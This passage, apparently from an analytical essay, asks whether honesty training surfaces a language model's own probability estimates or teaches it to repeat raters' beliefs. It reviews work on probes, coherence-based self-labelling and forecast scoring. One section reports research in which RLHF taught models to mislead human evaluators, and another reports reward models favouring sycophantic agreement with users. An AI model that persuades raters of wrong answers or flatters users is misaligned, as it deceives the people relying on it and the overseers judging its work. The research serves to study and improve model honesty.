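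Written instructions make labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose that 30% of raters doubt the supplement, and the developer tells everyone to follow the published reviews. The labels become unanimous, which more than triples the penalty for honestly stating an estimate of 0.3, just as a majority vote would. The instructions also turn scattered disagreement into a systematic error, which a model copies more readily.

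Disagreement among experts can also disappear in the scoring. Lin and colleagues give each answer a truth score between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that it is true, but they convert the scores into "true" or "false" for their main results. Scores of 0.71 and 0.99 could then count the same. A model can avoid the problem by answering "I don't know", which Lin and colleagues count as truthful, but that answer gives no information about its estimate.

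Other data sets rely on other authorities. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used TruthfulQA and three more:

- FEVER, which contains facts about people, places and other entities taken from Wikipedia.
- SciQ, a set of science questions.
- 4,000 supposedly obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

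In an inspection of several hundred of the generated statements, 90–95% were objectively true or false. If the rest of the set is similar, 200 to 400 of its "facts" and "falsehoods" are partly matters of opinion, and a model determined which counted as facts and which as falsehoods. Asked about the supplement, an encyclopedia editor, a science teacher and GPT-4 would probably all give the answer found in most of the papers.

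### A political lean from factual training

Fulay and colleagues used these data sets to test whether training on plain facts changes how a model scores political statements. They trained and tested reward models in three steps:

1. They searched the data for political content and removed it. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1% of each of the others.
2. They paired true answers with false ones and fine-tuned base models from the Pythia family, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to give the true answers higher scores.
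3. They had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written each pair, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

One pair consists of a left-leaning statement that investing in clean energy will create jobs and a right-leaning statement that clean energy subsidies distort the market.

Fulay and colleagues trained models of three sizes on four data sets, using five different splits of the data for each of the 12 combinations. In 11 of the 12, the models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap usually grew with model size. Three public reward models trained on people's preferences between replies also favoured the left-leaning statements. The larger ones did so more strongly, though the three also differed in their training data and methods.

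The reward models' political lean varied by topic. The table shows how much higher they scored left-leaning statements than right-leaning ones, as calculated from the regression that Fulay and colleagues report. A negative number means the right-leaning statements scored higher. The two kinds of reward model may use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on people's preferences | Trained on factual data |
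|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labor unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The leads in the right-hand column are small. If rewards have their usual meaning, a lead of 0.23 implies that a rater would prefer the left-leaning statement about 56% of the time. Strong optimization could still amplify this preference. By the formula of Shapira and colleagues, a model that starts out equally likely to produce either statement would produce the left-leaning one about 76% of the time when *β* is 5.

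### Where the lean might come from

One possibility is that **the labels carried a political belief**. Nonpolitical facts can make a political claim more plausible, and the people who choose which facts to include may have political views. If the models had learned facts that support left-leaning positions, the lean would probably be strongest on subjects where science matters most. But in the models trained on factual data, it was much stronger on labor unions than on climate change. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Fulay and colleagues had removed the climate questions they found.

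The lean might instead come from **an association learned in pretraining**. A base model may have learned from its training documents that people who write in a careful, factual style also tend to hold certain political views. Training it to prefer true statements could then also raise the scores it gives those views. Larger models learn more such associations, which would explain why the lean usually grew with size. Fulay and colleagues also suggest that what the models learned about politicised issues in pretraining may have influenced how the lean differed between topics. Something similar may have happened when Western-written answers to everyday requests made Chinese models more truthful about censored subjects.

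If this explanation is right, the lean fits neither hypothesis about honesty training. No annotator labelled an opinion about labor unions as true, so the training did not install a rater's belief about them. It brought out an association with the kind of text in which true statements appear, rather than the model's own estimate. The same could happen with the supplement. If the model has learned that truthful writing resembles a journal abstract, training it to prefer truth might make it more likely to repeat the abstracts' conclusion.

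**Flaws in the data** could also cause the lean. For example, words such as "not" might be common both in false answers and in right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that has no pretraining and uses only sequences of up to three words. When they trained it on the generated facts, it showed a lean like the reward models', so wording may well explain the result for that data set. They found no clear relationship on the other three.

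The political statements may be flawed too. When Fulay and colleagues had a small Google model classify them, it gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. The researchers say they cannot entirely rule out that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the two sides in different styles.

The association from pretraining seems the most likely explanation for the three data sets where wording does not account for the lean, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could train the same models with the labels reversed, so that false answers score higher. The lean should turn to the right if it depends on truth and stay where it is if it comes from the style of the political statements. Training on arithmetic and spelling would help separate the other two explanations, since correct sums are unlikely to reflect anyone's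 political beliefs.

Santurkar and colleagues had already found in 2023, as Fulay and colleagues recount, that base models tended to lean further right and shifted left after fine-tuning. Developers usually train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so that result could not show which of them caused the shift. The later experiments by Fulay and colleagues suggest that truthfulness training might contribute, but they covered only reward models and did not include training a model with those rewards and asking it questions.

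Many of the political statements are also about what governments should do, so they are not true or false in the way a claim about the supplement is. The censored Chinese models are better evidence that a developer's position on disputed facts can influence a model's answers, though those models still retained many of the facts beneath their censored answers.

### Rewarding what convinces the raters

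Raters can also reward false answers that they did not believe beforehand, if the model argues for them well enough. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Reinforcement learning from ratings was not intended to make the models misleading, but it made them better at convincing these people and no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

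Ratings can reward a model for defending its wrong answers more persuasively. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an average approval of 60%. If the model learns to defend its wrong answers well enough that raters approve 65% of them, its average approval rises to 72.5%. A developer who saw only the ratings would conclude that the model had become more truthful, even though it was still right only half the time.

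Learning to persuade raters is different from imitating what they already believe, because a persuasive model can change their beliefs. For the supplement, both effects would probably lead the model to say that it works. A fluent summary of five favourable papers is easy to check and sounds convincing, whereas the case against the supplement depends on unpublished trials. On other questions the two effects might conflict, and a model could learn to argue raters out of a correct belief.

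Approval can mislead even without a persuasive argument. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured replies that agreed with a user's mistake. In the current version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

### What OpenAI asks for

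In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there were several perspectives on a subject, the models were to give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

The evidence usually supports what most papers accept, but most papers accept that the supplement works, while the probability that it does, given all the evidence, is only 0.3. An annotator who counted papers and one who took unpublished trials into account could both believe they were following the instruction, yet they would reward opposite answers.

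OpenAI also told its models to express uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would affect what the user does. By default, the models were supposed to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user asked for them. This makes answers easier to read but harder to check for calibration, because "It probably doesn't work" could mean a 10% or a 40% chance that it works.

OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This description concerns the model's own knowledge and doubt, so it is closer to honesty than to agreement with an outside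 authority. The revision may mostly change the presentation, since Mowshowitz compared the new text with an earlier one and found the two philosophically and practically similar.

A new specification also doesn't change a model by itself. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised text and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

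### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's specification for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in it that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The listed contributors include several Claude models, so some of the specification's writers are products of earlier post-training.

Anthropic's constitution addresses disagreement more directly than OpenAI's October 2025 text did. Anthropic wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes, to base its confidence on evidence and reasoning even when official scientific or government bodies disagree, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as a breach of honesty.

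Taken literally, this requires Claude to be a direct reporter. If Claude estimated a 0.3 probability that the supplement works, it should say that the supplement probably doesn't work, even if a health agency had endorsed it.

Other parts of the constitution make this less certain. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that doing so could make their opinions more alike. The constitution also allows Claude to decline to share an opinion and still count as honest. A user who asked about the supplement might therefore get a balanced summary of the papers instead of an estimate.

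Anthropic also trains Claude on more specific guidelines, some of which it may not publish widely. One example it gives is guidance on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. If Claude learned from such a guideline to trust peer-reviewed papers over blogs, the guideline could affect its answer about the supplement more than the general principle of calibration does, especially if the only count of the unpublished trials was on a blog.

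The two companies' texts differ in emphasis, but neither settles what a model should conclude from a biased literature. OpenAI's October 2025 version did not define what counts as scientific support, and Anthropic's constitution does not define what counts as a good reason to disagree with experts. The people or models that score answers in training have to decide these points.

### From the specification to the score

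A developer can ask for the model's own estimate, but a grader who sees only the answer can compare it only with the grader's own beliefs, not with that estimate. OpenAI's October 2025 version shows how this could affect training. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose a developer turned this ranking into scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4. The table shows the average score of each answer about the supplement. The first column of scores uses the model's own estimate of 0.3.

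| Answer | Grader knows the truth | 70% of graders believe it works | All graders believe it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It works" | −2.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| "It probably works" | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It probably doesn't work" | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |
| "It doesn't work" | 0.2 | −2.2 | −4 |

The written ranking is the same in every column, but the best answer changes from "it probably doesn't work" to "it probably works" and then to "it works". So graders can faithfully apply an honesty rule and still reward a model for repeating what the graders themselves believe.

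The ranking also doesn't determine how much a model should hedge. If a confident wrong answer lost 2 points instead of 4, "it doesn't work" would earn an average of 0.8 from a grader who knows the truth, and the hedged version only 0.4. The model would then score best by not expressing its doubt. So whoever chooses the scores decides how certain the model will sound, even if the specification stays the same.

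Graders could try to reward good reasoning instead of agreement. A grader applying Anthropic's rule on calibration might believe the supplement works but still approve a careful argument that it probably doesn't. The model would then be penalized less for disagreeing with graders, but it would also be rewarded more for arguments that merely sound careful, as in the experiments of Wen, Zhong and colleagues. This approach would work best where graders can check each step, for example by looking up how many registered trials were never published.

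Easy examples in a specification are unlikely to solve the problem. A direct reporter and a rater imitator would both handle them correctly, so training on them could produce either one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's 2026 version have "overdetermined answers" and don't show what the company wants in difficult cases.

High scores for following a specification are ambiguous for the same reason. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its Model Spec, which includes default behaviours for honesty and factuality. A high score can show that a model behaves as OpenAI intends, but showing that its answers match its latent estimates requires measuring those estimates separately.

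### Rules about what to say

Some rules apply whatever the model's estimate is. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to claim confidently that they are conscious or that they are not, and gave a sample answer that treats the question as open. It called this answer a practical choice that it believed reflected the scientific consensus and that would be "simple to remove for research purposes". A model could follow this rule whether its latent estimate of the probability that it is conscious was 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99.

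OpenAI also told its models to answer as if they did not know dangerous or confidential information when a straight answer would reveal it. This creates a gap between what the model states and what a probe can detect. A researcher who found such a gap would have found hidden knowledge, but not a failure of training, because OpenAI intended the gap.

In both cases, the answer is evidence about the rule, not the model's estimate. The same is true of an answer about the supplement if a developer instructs its models to follow published reviews. A model that says "it works" under this instruction might still have an estimate of 0.3, and removing the instruction might bring it out. But if graders had rewarded "it works" thousands of times, removing the instruction might not change the answer.

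Researchers could separate these influences by training four copies of a model, two with a specification that tells them to follow published reviews and two with one that asks for their own assessment. Within each pair, one copy would have graders who think the supplement works and the other graders who doubt it. If the answers differed only between the specifications, the models would have learned a rule from their specification. If the answers changed with the graders even when the specification asked for the model's own assessment, the graders' beliefs would have influenced them.

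The researchers could check whether the latent estimate had changed too by using the indirect test suggested earlier. They would ask each copy to predict the result of a large new trial, as long as its training had not covered such predictions. If a copy said "it works" but predicted that the trial would find no effect, training would have changed only what it reports. If it also predicted success, while the untrained model had predicted failure, training would probably have changed the estimate too.

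## Can training reach the model's own estimate without raters' opinions?

Developers who don't want to reward raters' beliefs need another training signal. Researchers have mainly tried two: consistency among a model's judgments, and real-world outcomes.

### A truth signal without labels

The probes described earlier mostly learned from statements that people had marked true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without the marks. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true:

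1. They write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. They record the model's activations for both versions. They then subtract the average for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. They fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*₊ for "yes" and *p*₋ for "no", by minimizing the average of

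loss = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

4. They take the average of *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋ as the probability that the answer is "yes".

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything and have zero loss.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on true labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt. This cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not hurt its probe. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models' accuracy, so this is limited evidence that the method can recover a model's own estimate when its answers are false.

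A probe that is certain the supplement works has a loss of zero, and so does one that is certain it doesn't, so the loss doesn't determine which answer the probe gives. A probe that reports the latent estimate, 0.3 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", has a loss of 0.09. One that reports the share of favourable papers, 0.71 and 0.29, has a slightly lower loss of 0.084. The method therefore pushes the probe away from the latent estimate and slightly favours the corpus consensus over it.

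The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy, which requires true labels. They also describe a way to choose that could, in principle, work without labels.

### Whatever stands out most

The problem extends beyond the supplement. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a probe can have zero loss while tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. The probe only has to answer with certainty, "yes" when the property is present and "no" when it is absent.

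The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. In one, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes detected the random word perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review. The probes' answers matched her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice answered questions about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt didn't include her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still gave the answer she would have given, while other label-free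 methods mostly gave the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated an opinion, a probe could have checked only whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one before it. But their broader argument doesn't depend on Alice. Keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are often as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic would rule out "Banana" and "Shed" but not a coherent body of opinion. "What the journals conclude" is one such body, and for the supplement it is probably more prominent in the model than the answer that accounts for unpublished trials.

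### Training a model on its own labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents a method that fine-tunes a base model on labels the model generated itself. The algorithm, called internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels with a high score:

score = *α* × Σ log P(label *i* | question *i* and all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest, and *α* sets how much this counts against contradictions. If two solutions to a mathematical problem give different answers, for example, marking both as correct is a contradiction. The search goes as follows:

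1. Label a few questions at random (eight usually works well) and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another question, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
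5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The last column is for contrast-consistent probes on the same tasks.

| Task | Reference or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels | Contrast-consistent probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% (reference) | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
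| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (reference) | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chat reply | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% (reference) | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

The result on blog posts is the best evidence that a model can report more than raters know. The reference answers came from the bloggers themselves, and human annotators guessed right only about 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels did almost 20 points better, so it can't have been repeating the annotators' beliefs. The result for chat replies looks similar but is weaker evidence, because the reference answer there was the majority vote of four people.

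TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, is closest to the supplement example, but its result is the least reliable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the algorithm's consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the true labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule required the model to give them the same label, either true or false. A model that knew only that London is a capital could then label the other three correctly too.

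Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the algorithm. On the chat replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. But much simpler methods came close to the published results. Showing a base model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no one's beliefs, so the examples must have helped the model apply something it already had. Feeding the model's predictions back as new examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100% of that gap.

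When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels added roughly another 10 percentage points of accuracy, while the model's own labels added less, and usually nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs taught the model something new. If so, a small set of correct labels mostly brings out the model's own estimates, while the extra improvement from a large set comes from what the labels taught it.

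None of this shows that the algorithm would bring out an estimate that conflicts with the literature. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes coherence as a preference for labels that are simple to describe given what the pretrained model has learned. Suppose we can label 100 claims about treatments either by what journals conclude or by what holds up in later trials, and neither set of labels contains a contradiction. If the model can predict each label with a probability of 0.9 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second, the log probabilities sum to 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5 and 100 × ln 0.8 = −22.3, so the algorithm would choose the journals' conclusions. It would choose the labels based on later trials only if the model could predict them more easily.

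### Harder tests

Most of these experiments used convenient data, with about as many true claims as false ones and no feature more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these conveniences. They tested label-free methods and "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from true labels on a very easy task, such as which of two numbers is larger. They fed predictions back as examples instead of using internal coherence maximization, which needs more compute.

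The methods sometimes followed prominent features other than truth. When a character in the prompt agreed at random with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the researchers asked which statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This is a bad sign for the supplement, because the methods followed political leaning even though the prompt clearly asked about factual correctness.

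**Unbalanced data.** The researchers tested how well the methods could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on commands that were 99% or 100% safe. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on the unbalanced data, exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B model. However, some probes trained only on wrong mathematical solutions did as well as those trained on a balanced set.

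**Unanswerable questions.** A good method should report high confidence on mathematics and low confidence on political value judgments, which have no correct answer. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them reported almost as much confidence on the political claims as on the mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues tested whether combining methods would help. They trained probes on the contrast-consistent loss and the easy labelled task together, and pooled 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or its accuracy on the easy task. The only probes that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on the PolitiFact statements were some of the pooled ones. But no combination worked reliably on all the tests. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these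 methods where they have no true labels to check against.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Another way to avoid raters' opinions is to ask the model for a probability and score the forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters always get the best expected score by stating the probability they hold, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Log loss is strictly proper, as the earlier calculation with rater labels implied. So is the Brier score used in the replication contests, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

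Suppose that 30% of claims like the one about the supplement turn out to be true. The average penalty for answering *q* is

0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.3)²

which is lowest when *q* is 0.3.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
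| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Without the squares, the average penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so the model would do best by answering 0, just as it does best by answering a flat "no" when it is rewarded for correct answers.

The advantage of answering 0.3 appears only over many claims. If the model trained repeatedly on the supplement alone, and the supplement turned out not to work, 0.01 would always score better than 0.3. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalizes that outcome.

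Even over many claims, a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee surfacing. If a model's latent estimate for each claim were 0.5, answering 0.5 would give the best expected score according to that estimate. But if only 30% of the claims were true, training would still move the model's answer towards 0.3. The answer would become more accurate, but it would no longer match the estimate the model started with.

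*Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training on real-world outcomes improved forecasts more than repeated prompting did. In a follow-up, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. The model saw only articles published before a cut-off date. They left out the usual penalty for changing the model, because it would have rewarded staying close to the old forecasts as well as making good ones.

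Training with log loss cut the model's calibration error on 965 new questions from 0.110 to 0.043, but raised its AUROC only from 0.725 to 0.741. It therefore did much more to correct how high the probabilities were than to improve how they ranked the questions. Part of what the model learned may be that most events in such questions don't happen, since only 27% of those in the training data did.

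Turtel and colleagues trained models with five strictly proper scoring rules, and the models' calibration errors ranged from 0.043 to 0.095. All five rules reward the same honest answer, so if training had only uncovered a fixed estimate, the forecasts should have been more alike. The worst calibrated model was trained with a rule that gives most weight to forecasts near 0.5, and so gives little reward for telling a 5% chance from a 15% one. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences.

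### The probability scale and the knowledge

Igoe and colleagues also trained models on the results of biological experiments. Their 96,000 hypotheses concerned whether a drug changes a gene's activity in cancer cells, whether cancer cells need a certain gene to grow, or whether a genetic variant is associated with a trait. Each hypothesis came with up to 16 results from related experiments. The researchers replaced the output layer of a Qwen model with one that produces a single probability, then trained the whole network with log loss.

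The trained classifier reached an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.752 for Claude Opus 5, the best untrained frontier model. Its Brier score was 0.177, below the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. Versions that stated their probability in words ranked hypotheses less well, with AUROCs of 0.773 and 0.733, but were better calibrated.

The classifier was trained on two kinds of hypothesis and tested on the third to see what carried over to new subjects. The table shows how much of the improvement from training on all three kinds remained. The ranking figures measure how well the forecasts separated true hypotheses from false ones.

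| Kind of hypothesis left out | Calibration improvement kept | Ranking improvement kept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

Training may have brought out a sense of probability the model already had, while teaching it biology. The model improved on subjects absent from training, which suggests that the training brought out something already there. The calibration also seems to have required little new information. Igoe and colleagues got nearly the same calibration by rescaling an untrained model's probabilities with a simple formula, although fitting the formula requires true labels.

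But the calibration could have a simpler explanation, because exactly or almost exactly half of the hypotheses in each of the three subjects were true. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may account for the transfer. A classifier that had learned only this proportion would be better calibrated on the third subject even if it couldn't rank the hypotheses there. It would also worsen an estimate of 0.3 for the supplement by moving it towards 0.5. A fairer test would use a held-out subject in which, say, only 20% of the hypotheses are true.

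The case that training added the knowledge is stronger, at least for genetic variants. The trained classifier gave the right answer an average probability of 0.73 before it saw any evidence, and the evidence added only 0.05. It had apparently learned associations from the training data, which was easier because people tend to inherit certain variants together, so the result for one almost reveals the result for another. The classifier had also trained on about 307,000 examples, or roughly three passes through the data, far more than confession training needed.

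For the genes that cancer cells need, the classifier's AUROC was near 0.5 (chance) without the evidence and rose by 0.18 with it. This looks more like skill at weighing results than memory. The skill didn't carry over to the other subjects, but that doesn't prove that training installed it, because a model might need examples from each subject before it can use an ability it already has. If training on a few hundred examples from a missing subject raised AUROC quickly, that would suggest the training was bringing out an existing ability.

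### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes keeping the flawed raters but telling the model about their flaws. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator whose standard it reflects. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data.

Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on political articles written from four openly partisan perspectives, each labelled with its perspective. They then asked for articles under the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. Before any of this training, the model had been even-handed 82.0% of the time, though it refused to answer more often. The labels therefore prevented a little under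 half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the biased articles.

The other experiment rewarded a Qwen model for agreeing with users' answers to simple addition problems. During training, the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, from 50% to 150%. The researchers then tested the model with a stated suggestibility of 0%. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information, but the method worked well in only six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

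For the supplement, developers could label some ratings as coming from people who had read only the published papers and others as coming from statisticians who had also counted the missing trials. They could then ask for an answer that would satisfy someone with all the evidence. The model might give its latent estimate, since that is its best guess at what such a person would conclude. Or it might imitate how people imagine an ideal expert, who could well be a professor citing the published papers. Training doesn't determine which it does, because no one rewarded answers to that request. Developers also have to know how their raters go wrong to write the labels, which is easy with an artificial suggestibility score but hard with a misconception the developers share.

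### What people still decide

People choose the questions and wording for every one of these methods, and those choices can determine what the model learns. In one task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing it had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. People have to supply any standard the model wouldn't apply on its own, and check that the model is applying the one they intended.

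Training on outcomes also depends on who records them. If developers score forecasts about supplements against the conclusion of the next published paper, and 5 of every 7 published papers are favourable, the best answer under a proper scoring rule is 0.71. The rule would then reward the corpus consensus as reliably as it would otherwise reward 0.3. Igoe and colleagues took their genetic associations from a catalogue of published findings, which contains few negative results, so they had to balance the data artificially.

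The definition of an outcome matters even when the record is complete. In the genetic data, a hypothesis counted as supported only if the result was in the right direction and passed a strict threshold of statistical significance. About 85% of the unsupported hypotheses failed because they missed the threshold, and some of those may still be true. A model trained on these labels learns how likely a study is to pass the threshold, which also depends on the study's size. Turtel and colleagues dropped events that they could not settle unambiguously, but doing so would also remove many of the questions on which raters disagree.

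For the supplement, developers could take labels from large trials whose organisers commit to publishing the result and define success before they collect data. People would still choose the dose and how to measure memory, but their beliefs about whether supplements work would have much less influence on the labels. But such trials are slow and expensive, and a model would need the results of many of them to learn that only about 30% of claims like this one hold up.
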